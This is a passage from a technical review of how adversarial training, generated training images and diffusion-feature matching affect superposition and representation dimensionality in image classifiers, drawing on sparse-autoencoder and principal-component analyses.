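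Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. The autoencoder converts a layer's activations h into a much longer list of candidate features, keeps only the K most active and tries to rebuild h from them:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b),\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{SAE}}=\lVert h-W_{\mathrm{dec}}z\rVert^2$$

If the layer combines many overlapping features, a few of them should not be enough to reconstruct its activations, so the reconstruction loss should be high. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, setting K to 8, 16 or 32. For each K, the more robust networks had a lower loss. Attacks also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

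They write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the loss. Adversarial training could lower it by discarding detail, which would make the representation simpler. If almost all the variation in a layer lay along 16 directions, an autoencoder with 32 active features could reconstruct it nearly perfectly, however much the underlying features overlapped.

Later work also casts doubt on a simple link between robustness and superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features from how the autoencoder's total activation is divided among them. With p_i for the share of feature i, the effective number is

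$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

The measure equals 2 when two features are equally active and about 1.4 when activity is split 90–10. Adversarial training lowered it in narrow networks and on harder tasks, but raised it in wide networks and on easier tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. The study used perturbation budgets of 0.1 to 0.3. If these are ℓ∞ budgets, even the smallest is about three times the usual 8/255, so milder training might have a different effect.

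*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers an explanation for the reduction in artificial networks. Elimadi gave such a network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training removed exactly the weak ones. This agrees with the 2019 account, in which robust networks stop relying on non-robust features. But the setup almost guarantees the result. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or around 1, and no weak feature could exceed 0.2, so an attacker could erase or fake any of them several times over.

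Huang and colleagues applied the autoencoder test to their own ImageNet networks. Adding generated images to adversarial training lowered the reconstruction loss, and adding matching lowered it further. They found similar patterns on CIFAR-10. Because the evidence on superposition is conflicting, the safest reading is that a small number of active features describes these representations better. These results do not establish that reduced overlap caused the gain in robustness.

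### How many directions carry the class

Generated images and matching have different effects on the last hidden layer. Huang and colleagues measured this with *classification dimension*, which *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced. It is the smallest K for which the network's final classifier keeps most of its accuracy when given only the layer's K strongest principal components. Huang and colleagues required 99% of the original clean accuracy, and also recorded which K gave the highest accuracy on attacked images. Their networks were WRN-28-10s trained on CIFAR-10, with 640 channels in this layer.

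| Number of components | AT | AT + DRA | DM-AT | DM-AT + DRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for 99% of clean accuracy | 14 | 42 | 11 | 15 |
| Giving the highest robust accuracy | 9 | 22 | 11 | 23 |

A ten-class linear classifier uses at most nine directions of the representation, because only the differences between its ten scores affect its answer. With AT and DM-AT, these directions lie almost entirely within the strongest components. Standard networks can also have low component counts. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that three standard networks kept their accuracy with 14 to 16 components, under a somewhat different criterion.

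Despite the 42 components for AT + DRA, the classifier still uses at most nine directions. These now lie partly in weaker components, ranked below stronger ones that carry other information. This would be expected from matching a diffusion model, because its features hold more than the class. Huang and colleagues go further and interpret the extra components as robust features. The second row of the table somewhat supports this, because with matching, robust accuracy peaked at 22 or 23 components instead of 9 or 11.

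Adding components beyond the peak lowered robust accuracy. This suggests that attacks on these networks do much of their damage through low-variance directions, to which CKA is largely insensitive. Removing those directions may not be an effective defence, however, because an attacker who knew about the removal could target the remaining ones.

Matching lowered the autoencoder's reconstruction loss on CIFAR-10 but raised the number of components needed for clean accuracy, so a loss of detail is unlikely to explain the lower loss. Generated images lowered both numbers, so a loss of detail could still explain their effect.

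Generated images may have this effect because they supply many more examples of each class. A network that sees the same 50,000 images repeatedly can memorise their peculiarities, while one that sees millions benefits more from learning what members of a class have in common. Huang and colleagues add that generated images may be easier to classify than real ones, and suggest that this could matter more than image quality. Selection probably helps make them easier. Wang and colleagues kept only the top-scoring fifth of their images for the 1-million set, and *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which Huang and colleagues cite on this point, describes discarding the 20% that a classifier scored lowest. But Wang and colleagues did not filter their larger sets, which gave even better results.

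Matching changes what the network must represent about each image without changing the images themselves. A second autoencoder test on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this. For each image, Huang and colleagues measured the distance between the two most similar directions among the 32 active features. Matching increased this distance with or without generated images, while generated images alone had no comparable effect.

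The benefits of matching and of training on generated images still overlap to some extent. On CIFAR-10, matching added 2.4 points of robust accuracy without generated images, but 0.7 with 1 million and 0.6 with 20 million, although the network trained without generated images was slightly deeper. On ImageNet, adding generated images reduced the gain from matching from 1.3 points to 0.7 for the ViT-B/16, but only from 2.4 to 2.1 for the ConvNeXt-B.
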